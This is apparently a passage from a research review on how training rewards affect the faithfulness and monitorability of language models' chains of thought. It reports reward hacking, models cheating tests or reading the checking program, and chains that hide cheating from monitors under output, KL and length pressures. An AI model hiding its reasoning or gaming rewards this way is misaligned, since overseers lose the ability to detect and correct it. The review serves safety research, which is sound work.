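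The most direct attempt to vary the balance between the two rewards comes from Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics with the reward

*R* = λ × *R*_process + (1 − λ) × *R*_outcome.

The process part of the reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome part was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Every version trained for 580 training steps, or about 186,000 attempts. The results below use 1 − λ, the weight on the outcome part, as a rough measure of how much outcome-reward training each version received.

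| Weight on outcome | Accuracy, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions | Average deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| 0 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 49.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

Training on process rewards alone gave the most accurate model and the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that it gave higher step validity, but their results show the opposite. Validity was much higher with a little outcome reward added, and in between with outcome reward alone. Validity did not decline steadily as the outcome weight increased, and there are no validity figures for the two mixtures that would show the shape of the curve.

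A plausible reason for the poor result at zero is that the process reward checked calculations one at a time. The model trained on it wrote long chains, sometimes repeated steps, and often contradicted itself. If repeated correct steps count toward the score, adding three of them to a chain with two correct steps and one wrong one raises its score from 0.67 to 0.83. Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is sound 95% of the time, a four-step chain is entirely sound 81% of the time and a ten-step chain 60%.

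The evidence is thin, though, because each row is a single training run and the validity figures come from only 45 questions. In order of outcome weight, the trained models produced 10, 27 and 18 valid chains, and the untrained model produced 25. If the questions are treated as independent samples, the gap between 10 and 27 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but the gaps between 10 and 18 and between 18 and 27 may not be. A third of the 45 questions need six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test set.

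In the model trained only on process rewards, 64% of steps matched the reference, compared with 79% in the untrained model. This drop is particularly hard to explain because training had rewarded almost exactly this quantity.

The outcome reward's weight is also a poor measure of how much outcome training a model gets, because a score affects training only if it varies between attempts at the same problem. Suppose the process score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the outcome score has one of 0.5, its value when half the attempts are right. If the two scores vary independently and their weights sum to 1, outcome weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the outcome score 7%, 86% and 99.8% of the variance in reward, so training with equal weights would be mostly outcome training.

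On those assumptions, the run with a weight of 0.9 would be almost the same as pure outcome training, yet its final accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. Until someone repeats the runs with several seeds, the experiment is most useful for showing that a process reward can make reasoning less valid.

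### Why developers often leave step rewards out

Step rewards have improved accuracy in some training runs. Wang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from worked solutions and trained it further on their completion-based step rewards. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. When they instead used a reward model that scored whole solutions, accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the steps became more valid or faithful.

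*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from process rewards. The researchers trained three small models on long chains of equations and logical rules, half of which had a missing or altered link that made the question unanswerable. They divided the reasoning by sentence, by line and by explicit markers, and tried both rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately and blending the two rewards. They scored the steps using a language-model judge, matches with intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave any of the models a useful learning signal on either task. However, the tasks were extremely hard for the models, and ordinary outcome training mostly failed on them too, so the result doesn't show that step rewards are useless where a model can make some progress.

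DeepSeek reported similar difficulties in its 2025 paper on R1, the reasoning model that made large-scale outcome training widely known, and gave three reasons for not using a process reward model. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. Second, it is hard to check whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned reward model tends to lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. Repeatedly retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at reranking answers and guiding a search.

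Later work supports the concern about hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn quirks of the reward model that are unrelated to better reasoning. The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that process reward models often beat outcome ones at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. This difference makes sense because a reward model that ranks solutions from a fixed model scores only the mistakes that model already makes. Training, however, makes any text that wrongly gets a high score more common.

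These objections mostly concern performance and cost. They matter for faithfulness because they explain why so many reasoning models get step supervision from worked examples at the start, then little or none during outcome training. Rewards that target faithfulness itself are a separate approach and fail in different ways.

### How often right answers come from wrong steps

The case for rewarding steps also depends on how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems with a reference. Mismatches between the validity of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer were extremely rare for every model they tested. They attribute this to the large answer space, which makes a model unlikely to reach the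 right number by accident.

The second task was to judge which of two responses is better and explain why. Guessing gives the correct verdict half the time, and models often gave a correct verdict with a flawed explanation. This happened in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge responses. In one example, a model correctly preferred an accurate answer about the French Revolution, but justified its choice by the answer's structure and said both answers were factually correct.

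The gap between the tasks is probably real, but both sets of figures have weaknesses. Explanations counted as flawed if they differed too much from a human critique, so some may have made valid points that the human didn't. In mathematics, a language-model judge may miss mistakes, just as the jury accepted most of the faulty security analyses. Other measurements in mathematics are also less reassuring. Uesato and colleagues' annotators found faulty steps behind more than a tenth of correct answers, as did Puduppully and colleagues' program on its hardest problems, though the models were older or much smaller.

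If right answers almost always come with valid steps, a step-correctness reward adds little to an outcome reward, because both go to the same attempts. This helps explain why step rewards bring modest gains in mathematics. They should matter more where there are few possible answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave extra reward for explanations that resembled human ones, and after about 70 training steps their models became better at picking the preferred response than models trained on verdicts alone. They gave the bonus only when the verdict was right, so that a model could not earn it with a good explanation of a wrong choice.

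None of this tests whether the reasoning is faithful, since attempt D at the face-mask problem would count as a success on both measures.

### Supervised reasoning first, outcome training second

Most developers apply the two kinds of training one after the other rather than combining them in a single reward. One hope is that a model that starts out faithful will stay faithful afterwards. In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such a start for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images.

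They had a model write reasoning in labelled units: what the image shows, what the question requires, intermediate inferences and a final prediction. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, then deleted one unit at a time and had the model answer again. They kept an example only if at least one deletion made the answer wrong and a larger model gave the reasoning full marks for faithfulness, visual grounding, consistency and causal relevance, which left 60,000 examples. They trained models to imitate 20,000, 40,000 or all 60,000 of these, then gave them outcome-reward training on 20,000 other questions.

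| Examples imitated | Accuracy before outcome training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| 20,000 | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| 40,000 | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| 60,000 | 78.9% | 79.4% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first 20,000 examples, and outcome training added less than a point in every case. Gao, Lee and colleagues conclude that starting with faithful examples reduced reasoning unsupported by the image, but they report only accuracy and reward during training. Repeating their deletion test after outcome training would have shown whether the answers still depended on the reasoning. They also had no comparison model trained to imitate the same amount of unfiltered reasoning, so the gain may come from practice on similar questions rather than the faithfulness of the examples.

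The filter is fairly permissive. A chain with ten units can pass even if only one affects the answer, and the deletion test can't detect influences that the chain leaves out. The earlier experiment with 2 to 512 demonstrations is stronger evidence that a good start helps, because causal importance had risen when it was measured after outcome training.

Training a model on correct reasoning first does not protect it if outcome training then rewards a shortcut. In their deductive-reasoning study, Liu and colleagues trained some models to imitate correct derivations, then applied outcome training. In the equation task, half the questions had no answer, so a model could score 50% by always replying "Unknown". After imitation, the best of the three models solved 33% of the answerable questions. Outcome training reduced this to 23%, while accuracy on the unanswerable ones stayed at 99.7%. The smallest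 model went from recognising 32% of the unanswerable questions to recognising all of them, but it still solved only 5% of the answerable ones.

In the logic task, one model ended up answering "Yes" to every question. Its answers no longer depended on the problem, so they could not have depended on what it wrote about each problem beforehand. But the model had scored only 54% after imitation training, barely better than chance, so outcome training probably didn't destroy a working method.

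Their remedy was to add a correct derivation as a sixth attempt, alongside the model's own five, for each problem during outcome training. With rewards of 0 and 1, if all five of the model's attempts fail, the standardised reward is about +2.24 for the derivation and −0.45 for each failed attempt, so the model learns to imitate the derivation. Without the derivation, the model would learn nothing from that problem. With this method, one of the models answered 99% of the equation questions correctly.

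This form of process supervision weakens as the model improves. When all five attempts are right, the derivation gets no more reward than they do, so training stops pushing the model to imitate it, regardless of how the model reached its answers. (Liu, Dhole and colleagues also rewarded staying within a length limit, which changes these numbers a little.) The balance between imitation and outcome reward therefore shifts during the run, and a fixed mixing weight can't describe it.

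DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned without a supervised start, wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first had the model imitate thousands of long, readable examples. During the outcome training that followed, the chains began to mix languages again, especially if the training problems were in several languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with a similar start, language consistency fell steadily during training without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward slightly lowered performance.

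That is a dose-response pattern for one aspect of legibility, in a model that had learned from good examples. It isn't evidence of lost faithfulness, since a chain in two languages can reflect the model's reasoning as accurately as a chain in one. With the remedy, R1's training reward also no longer depended only on results.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes a model trained on graded steps, gives copies of it different amounts of training on outcomes alone, and measures faithfulness after each. Uesato and colleagues tested only one amount of outcome training. Xiong and colleagues followed many checkpoints, but their models had first learned to imitate reasoning chains that nobody had graded. Gao, Lee and colleagues selected for faithfulness before outcome training but didn't measure it afterwards. Palandye and colleagues varied the balance between process and outcome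 rewards, but they applied both together, to a model that hadn't first been trained with process supervision.

A small laboratory could run this experiment, since Palandye and colleagues ran each of their versions on a single graphics processor. The team could train a small model on step rewards, save it, and continue with the outcome reward alone for 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 training steps. Two controls would help to interpret the results: one model that continues with step rewards for the same number of training steps, and one that starts outcome training without the process-supervised stage. The training problems should include some with leaked answers or other shortcuts, because ordinary mathematics problems give a model few chances to use a method that its written reasoning omits.

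The number of test cases matters as much as the training. Uesato and colleagues had annotators check 200 correct solutions per model. With samples of that size, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in mistaken steps only if the rate rose from 11.4% to about 22%. Confirming the observed rise to 12.1% would take roughly 33,000 checked solutions per model, even if the annotators never disagreed. Automatic tests, such as planting hints or deleting steps, are the only practical way to collect that many cases.

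## Controlled experiments on what the reward can see

Several teams have trained copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards, so any consistent difference in the copies' reasoning must come from the reward. Some rewards depend only on the output, which is what the model writes after its chain of thought. Others constrain the reasoning indirectly, for instance by limiting its length. Rewards from a grader that reads the chain of thought constrain it most directly.

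### Penalties on the output that change the reasoning

OpenAI had proposed letting monitors used in training see only the output, so that training would put no pressure on the reasoning. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. They penalised models for mentioning something in the output, then checked whether the models also stopped mentioning it in the chain of thought, an effect called spillover.

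A penalty on the output can affect the chain in two ways, because it multiplies both terms of the training update, one for the chain and one for the output. Through the chain's term, it makes a chain less likely if penalised outputs tend to follow it. Suppose a model always copies its answer, and its output mentions the copying 80% of the time when its chain does and 20% of the time when its chain doesn't. With a penalty of 0.5 per mention, chains that don't mention the copying get 0.3 more reward on average, although the grader never reads them.

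The reward term for the output can also change the chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both. A model that learns to leave something out of its output can start leaving it out of its chain of thought too.

Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Reward targeting removes the product of the penalty and the chain's term from the update. "Mind & face" uses one model to write the chain and another to write the output, so training the output model does not change the reasoning model's parameters. The values in the table are averages over ten runs.

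| Task | What the penalty looked for in the output | Effect on the chain of thought | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle whose accepted answer appears only in the checking program (8 billion parameters) | The word "verifier", or any talk of reading the program | Fewer mentions of reading the program, though nearly all answers were still right | Mentions returned and reward stayed high |
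| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (14 billion) | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
| Questions with a random "correct" answer that a hint gives away (4 billion) | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned, but reward was close to zero |

Drori and colleagues' abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in monitorability or task performance with no loss in the other. The results support this for the puzzle and the polynomials. On the hinted questions, each remedy alone kept the hint visible but lowered the reward, and the two together produced a model whose reasoning was readable but which had learned little of the rewarded behavior.

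The polynomial task has a different weakness, because the behaviour it penalises is writing out the derivative. A chain without the derivative shows that the model has stopped doing this, at least in the text. Drori and colleagues agree that this is a large change in how the model reasons rather than obfuscation, in which misbehaviour continues but the chain no longer shows it. Only the puzzle therefore shows both real obfuscation and a remedy that doesn't reduce reward.

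The remedy runs two models at every step, which at most doubles the computation. In early, unoptimised tests, training took 30% longer.

### The objection that the task produced the result

The same group had published a first version of the experiment in July 2025, in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and a puzzle about the size of islands on a grid. They added a random number to each right answer to get the accepted answer, so solving the puzzle honestly always failed. The model could pass only by reading the accepted answer from the checking program or altering the program.

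Some runs penalised a single phrase in the output. The phrase almost vanished from the chain of thought too, but this is weak evidence, because a model could learn to avoid a few words everywhere. Other runs therefore penalised the output when a language model judged that it talked about reading the program. Talk of reading the program became rarer in the chain of thought as well. The model passed 82.6% of puzzles, compared with 93.8% in runs without the penalty.

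In a comment on the research note, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind framework on conflicting rewards, objected that the cheating needed little or no reasoning, that there was only one task of this kind, and that cheating was the only way to earn the reward. He added that the reward seemed designed to cause obfuscation. The judge saw the model's short explanation of each command but not the command itself, which Shah considered about as close as possible to grading the reasoning without looking at it.

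Shah also thought the effect was modest given the drop in pass rate. The judge's score for the chain of thought fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the pass rate fell by 11 percentage points. This could be a sign that rewards encouraging obfuscation make models less competitive.

One of the researchers replied that the effect hadn't been hard to find. The phrases they penalised were the first they had tried, though the judge's prompt had taken a few attempts. The researcher also reported one run of 40,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 in the earlier runs with the judge. The score for the chain of thought fell to 0.05, and the pass rate was 87%. Longer training thus made the reasoning less informative and recovered part of the lost performance. This counts against the idea that obfuscation hurts performance too much to persist, although the evidence is from a single run.

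The later paper addresses some of the objections by using three kinds of task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, but it doesn't address the objection that the cheating takes little reasoning. Drori and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results don't contradict evidence that models rarely obfuscate when they need the chain of thought to do the task. They still conclude that training only on outputs is not a viable way to avoid obfuscation, which is a broad conclusion to draw from small models on artificial tasks. Another reader of the research note expected spillover to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and output, but nobody has yet tested this by repeating the experiment across model sizes.

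### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

An output reward can also cause problems without penalising the model for mentioning particular things. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two copies of each model on identical prompts. One copy's reward matched the request in the prompt, while the other's was misspecified and rewarded something else. Using identical prompts matters because a monitor can catch many hint-driven answers just by noticing that the chain mentions the hint, and these prompts contained no hint.

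The experiments used three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each. The monitor read the task and the chain of thought but not the output. The ranges in the table cover the three models, each averaged over its seeds.

| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward | Outputs that hacked the reward | Monitor's g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within it | Exceeding it | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
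| Score two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | A higher score for the one from Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write a program | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

Copies trained on the true reward produced such outputs 5% of the time on average. Copies trained on the misspecified reward did so 87% of the time, and the monitor flagged 18% of those cases, so roughly 70% of these models' outputs were hacks that the monitor missed. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the outputs ran up to three times the limit.

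Yan and Hewitt describe this as a loss of monitorability, but they report that monitorability stayed low as hacking increased. The number of hidden hacks grew with training, while the share of hacks that a reader could detect was never high.

The rewards are as artificial as those in the research note, since they favor the opposite of the prompt's instructions. To test whether this contradiction explained their result, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. The average g-mean² fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. It rose for one of the three models, whose chains listed many topics to cover, which suggested that a long answer would follow.

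The programming results depended heavily on the random seed. In some runs, the two OpenAI gpt-oss models kept drafting their programs in the chain of thought, which let the monitor spot the faults. In other runs with the same reward and number of steps, their reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. For the 20-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of g-mean² across seeds was 0.27, as large as the average.

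A further experiment kept the misspecified reward but made the hacking much easier to detect. Yan and Hewitt showed another language model some outputs from the first training run with their rewards, and had it describe what the reward favoured. They then repeated the training with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts at each problem. The update treated every attempt as if the description had been absent, so the model learned to state the aim unprompted. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%, but false alarms rose too, so g-mean² increased less, from 0.13 to 0.37. The reward for the output was the same in both runs, so it can't have required the model to leave the aim out of its reasoning. It didn't constrain the reasoning, and the model mostly wrote about whatever the prompt contained.

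Yan and Hewitt measured how much the reasoning contributed to the hacking by giving the chains to the original, untrained model and having it write the output. On the programming task, the model hacked 28 percentage points more often with chains that stated the aim than with the earlier chains. On the word-limit task, the two kinds of chain led to almost the same amount of hacking. A list of many topics produces an overlong answer whether or not the chain includes length as a stated goal. The chain can therefore strongly influence the output without showing a reader what the model has learned to do.

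In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared two ways of optimising a 30-billion-parameter model for the same flawed reward. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, while the parameters stayed fixed. In one of the three tasks, the model received reward for agreeing with the delusions of simulated users who trusted AI, and for giving sensible answers to users who didn't.

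When the models hacked often, the rewritten prompts usually described the strategy in detail. The chains of thought from reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently, and generally only in passing. A prompt can convey a strategy only in words, whereas reinforcement learning can store it in the parameters. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the comparison favours prompts. It still shows that the same reward can leave a clear or a poor written record, depending on what the optimiser can change.

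### KL penalties

Many training recipes include terms that people don't usually think of as grading the reasoning, such as the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported preliminary evidence that this penalty can make reasoning less faithful.

They trained open models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them without cheating. The prompt described ways to cheat the tests and told the model not to use them. They rewarded the models for passing the tests and gave a smaller reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. The models learned to cheat with and without the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 usually wrote about the cheating in its chain of thought, but with it, the chain of thought more often read like an honest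 attempt at the problem, even though the program that followed cheated.

The proposed explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, including those in the chain of thought. The model has to change its program to earn the reward, but if it can cheat without writing out a plan, changing its reasoning only adds to the penalty. It can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by changing only the program. Consistent with this, the reasoning had changed less from the starting model's in the runs with unfaithful chains. When a reader deleted the reasoning from one of the institute's trained models, the model still cheated in all 20 samples.

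The theory of KL penalties is partly consistent with this, since it predicts that a model which starts out cheating mostly without saying so in its reasoning will continue to do so. But it doesn't explain why the reasoning began to mention the cheating when the researchers removed the penalty. Silent cheating was more common at the start, so it should then have grown faster.

Applying the penalty only to the program roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning but didn't eliminate it, so pressure on the reasoning tokens can't be the whole explanation. That pressure was also small, with the KL term making up about 2% to 3% of the total loss.

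The evidence comes from few runs, and the main comparison used three seeds of one model. The researchers also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its reasoning was often unfaithful without the penalty and almost always unfaithful with it. All the runs used the same few ways of cheating. The institute's team doesn't know whether the leading developers use such a penalty and is unsure how much the finding matters.

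### Length limits

Pressure to be brief also acts on the reasoning regardless of its content. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three common ways of applying it on the same mathematics problems. The first cuts off every attempt at a fixed length. The second states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. The third gives a bonus to correct attempts that are shorter than other attempts at the same problem. With three starting models and three target lengths for the second method, this made 15 combinations.

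Faithfulness, measured by how well the reasoning helps to predict the model's other answers, fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. The amount of shortening predicted the loss poorly. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the bonus for relative brevity cut the reasoning by 65%, yet the faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the stated targets cut the reasoning by around 70%, and the score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. Across the 15 combinations, the change in score correlated more strongly with the change in how consistently the model answered (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

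Monitorability held up better. When the prompt revealed a user's opinions, the monitor's g-mean² never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When the prompt contained a misleading remark about what most doctors would diagnose, most models lost 0.1 or less, but at the tightest target, 512 tokens, each of the three models lost more than 0.2. Acknowledging a user's opinions takes only a sentence, so a brief chain still has room for it, but chain length alone can't explain the results. One model wrote longer chains than another and was still much harder to monitor, because training had shortened its reasoning by a larger proportion.

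None of the 15 combinations was a copy trained on correctness alone, so some of the changes may come from the outcome reward rather than the pressure to be brief.

MacDermott and colleagues (2025) also varied training incentives, and they controlled for accuracy so that a change in ability would not be mistaken for a change in monitorability. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, though models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, which may be why the count was lower. The length penalty in Google DeepMind's coin-tracking experiment did reduce monitorability, so such a penalty may be harmless only while it leaves enough room for the reasoning the task needs.

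### Penalties for what the reasoning contains

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, tested the most direct kind of pressure by lowering a model's reward on programming tasks whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Light pressure could make the model more capable and better behaved. Under strong pressure, the model still cheated, though less often than one trained without the penalty, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating. OpenAI recommends against such strong pressure and warns that developers would struggle to tell when a model begins to hide its intent. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders during training.

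Letting the reward see the reasoning doesn't do harm in itself. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer, or that lets a second model recover the answer, improved both properties while accuracy stayed about the same. That reward encouraged informative text, whereas a model could avoid OpenAI's penalty by writing less informative text.

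### The target of the reward or the amount of training

Across these experiments, the target of the reward explains more than the amount of training. Yan and Hewitt's paired models shared a starting point, prompts and number of training steps, yet hidden hacking was common in one and rare in the other. When Drori and colleagues changed only a penalty on the output, mentions of the hint fell.

Comparing separate studies also makes it hard to argue that a given number of training attempts reduces faithfulness by a fixed amount. In the research note, 10,000 episodes with an output penalty were enough to make a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning less informative. Xiong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on about 1.6 million attempts, 160 times as many, without such a penalty, and its reasoning mostly became easier to monitor. The two studies used different tasks and measures,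 so the ratio is little guide to the size of either effect.

Once a reward favoured silence, further training increased its effect. The 40,000-episode run went further in the same direction as the shorter ones, and Yan and Hewitt's models produced more hidden hacks as training continued.

This comparison somewhat understates how much the amount of training could matter, because the researchers chose very different rewards but mostly trained for similar lengths of time. A fairer test would train copies of one model on several rewards and evaluate each copy at points such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. The programming results suggest that each combination of reward and amount of training would need many more than three seeds.

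"Target" also has to mean more than which text the grader reads. Yan and Hewitt's reward depended only on the output and never penalised an explanation, but most of the hacking still went unmentioned. A better guide is whether the model can do what is rewarded without writing about it. If it can, the reasoning depends on the model's existing habits and on side pressures such as a KL penalty, and the problem will not show up in a record of which graders saw the chain of thought.

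## Experiments that reward faithfulness directly

A loss of faithfulness during outcome training would matter less if developers could prevent it or undo it later. Process rewards for correct steps aren't designed to do this, and instruction-following data improved monitorability only as a side effect. Several teams have instead rewarded models for a measurable sign of faithful reasoning. Each sign is only a proxy for faithfulness, so the results depend on which behavior the reward reinforces.

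### Steps that a source supports

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions by combining facts from several documents. The data set lists the evidence each question needs, and some questions can't be answered because part of that evidence is missing. During training, a verifier checks whether each step relies only on the listed evidence, so a step fails if it uses a true statement from an irrelevant document.

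Ordinary outcome training gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Gui and colleagues instead reinforce only the supported steps in attempts that score above average, and discourage only the unsupported steps in attempts that score below average.

They also changed the reward for the answer. The reward for a right answer is the share of questions the model got wrong before training, a needless refusal gets zero, and the penalty for a wrong answer is the share the model got right before training. For a model that starts with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, if a question is certain to be answerable, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the answer is at least 78% likely to be right.

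Training with the new method raised the share of supported steps in the 7-billion-parameter model from 51.4% to 82.5%. Two methods that reward only outcomes produced no meaningful rise, although one of them raised the share of right answers on the test questions from 59.2% to 79.4%. The new method gave fewer right answers than that outcome-only method (75.7%), but also fewer wrong ones (5.9%, compared with 15.3%). Gui and colleagues measured how the filter and the new answer reward each affected answers, but not steps, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise in supported steps.

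The outcome-only runs don't show a loss that the new reward prevented. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) do report such a loss in *GRACE*. They trained three sizes of the same model on questions about documents and on logic questions from standardised exams. One version earned reward for matching the reference answer. The other also earned reward for the share of its steps that a second model judged the source text to support. Both versions lost reward if they left out the required steps or final answer. Two language models then scored how many of the trained models' steps were supported.

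| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

The first figure in each cell comes from Qwen3.5-27B and the second from Gemma-4-31B. With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's support score fell by three to four points. Its task scores rose from 50.7 to 53.5 on logic and from 17.7 to 39.1 on documents. Adding the step reward raised the support score above its starting level and improved the task scores slightly more, to 56.0 on logic and 40.1 on documents.

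The pattern is weaker in the larger models. Under the answer reward, the 8-billion-parameter model lost one or two points and the 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly. Changes that small are hard to interpret without repeated runs, especially because both judges make many mistakes on difficult steps. On a human-labelled test set, their scores for detecting unsupported steps (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were 75 and 77 out of 100.

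In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two versions improved at the same rate for about 400 of the 2,000 training steps. The version with only the answer reward then levelled off, while the other kept improving. This makes sense because attempts that earn the same answer reward can still differ in how well the source supports their steps.

### Support is not the cause of an answer

Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness, whether the source supports a step, from process faithfulness, whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer. They measure only the first, which is also what Gui and colleagues' check measures. Two of the chains labelled by Pham and colleagues' annotators show that the two kinds of faithfulness can conflict.

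One question asked for the main international airport in the city where a Swedish footballer's club is based. The model wrote that the club was in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and gave the right airport. Annotators marked the step unfaithful because the passages did not say where Bromma is. But the model had probably remembered this fact and used it, which would make the step an honest record of its reasoning. Annotators accepted a later step that simply stated that the club was based in Stockholm and cited the passages. A model trained on labels like these could learn to leave out the knowledge it relied on.

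In the other chain, a model misread a legal principle in its first step and corrected itself in the second. Only the second step counted as faithful, so the chain would receive half the step reward. Without the first step, it would receive the full reward, but a reader would no longer see that the model had corrected itself.

The smallest model's decline is therefore a loss of grounding under outcome training, which the step reward prevented. A separate test, such as planted hints, would be needed to determine whether the model also began to conceal what drove its answers.

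### Reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, instead reward the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. This measures how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

The calculation uses the group of attempts that common training methods already sample for each problem. If attempt *i* has chain *c_i* and output *y_i*, its reward is

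*r_i* = (1/|*y_i*|) × [log π(*y_i*|*x*, *c_i*) − log((1/*n*) Σ*_k* π(*y_i*|*x*, *c_k*))],

where |*y_i*| is the length of the output and *n* is the number of attempts. The first term is high if the model's own chain makes its output likely. The second is high if the other chains make that output likely too. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

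Every term is one of the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label which outputs involve cheating or which chains a monitor would catch. This is useful because developers can't list every kind of misbehaviour in advance. It also means training contains no particular monitor for the model to evade.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the chain must carry information about the output to be useful to a monitor, but that this is not enough. Let *a* be the fact that the monitor wants to know, such as whether a program cheats its tests. Reading the chain can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*(*a*; *c*|*x*)), where *I* stands for mutual information. If the chain carries 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information) about cheating, the most it can add is 10 percentage points. The total that training rewards is

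*I*(*y*; *c*|*x*) = *I*(*a*; *c*|*x*) + *I*(*y*; *c*|*x*, *a*).

The second part covers everything else about the output, so a chain of thought that lists a program's variable names increases the total without helping anyone detect cheating.

The objective also doesn't require the model to give the true cause of its answer in the chain. If a leaked answer makes the model answer 12 on every attempt at the face-mask problem, whatever its reasoning, all the chains earn zero, including any in which the model admits copying. If the model follows a hint on only some attempts, a chain that cites the hint and one with an invented argument for the same option can predict the answer equally well and earn the same reward.

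In an earlier draft, Anwar and colleagues tested whether the objective makes a model's reasoning mention considerations it would otherwise leave out. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on prompts, half of which contained clues that the scenario was an evaluation. Before training, 11.8% of its chains of thought on similar test prompts mentioned being tested. Afterwards, 7.2%, 23.0% or 28.1% did, depending on how strongly they penalised changes in the output. They ran each setting once. The model also complied with far fewer harmful requests after training, so the change in its reasoning could reflect different behaviour rather than greater openness about the same behaviour.

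### Preventing a loss during outcome training

Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with loopholes. In the programming task, a solution could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the models translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned full reward, even if it was meaningless.

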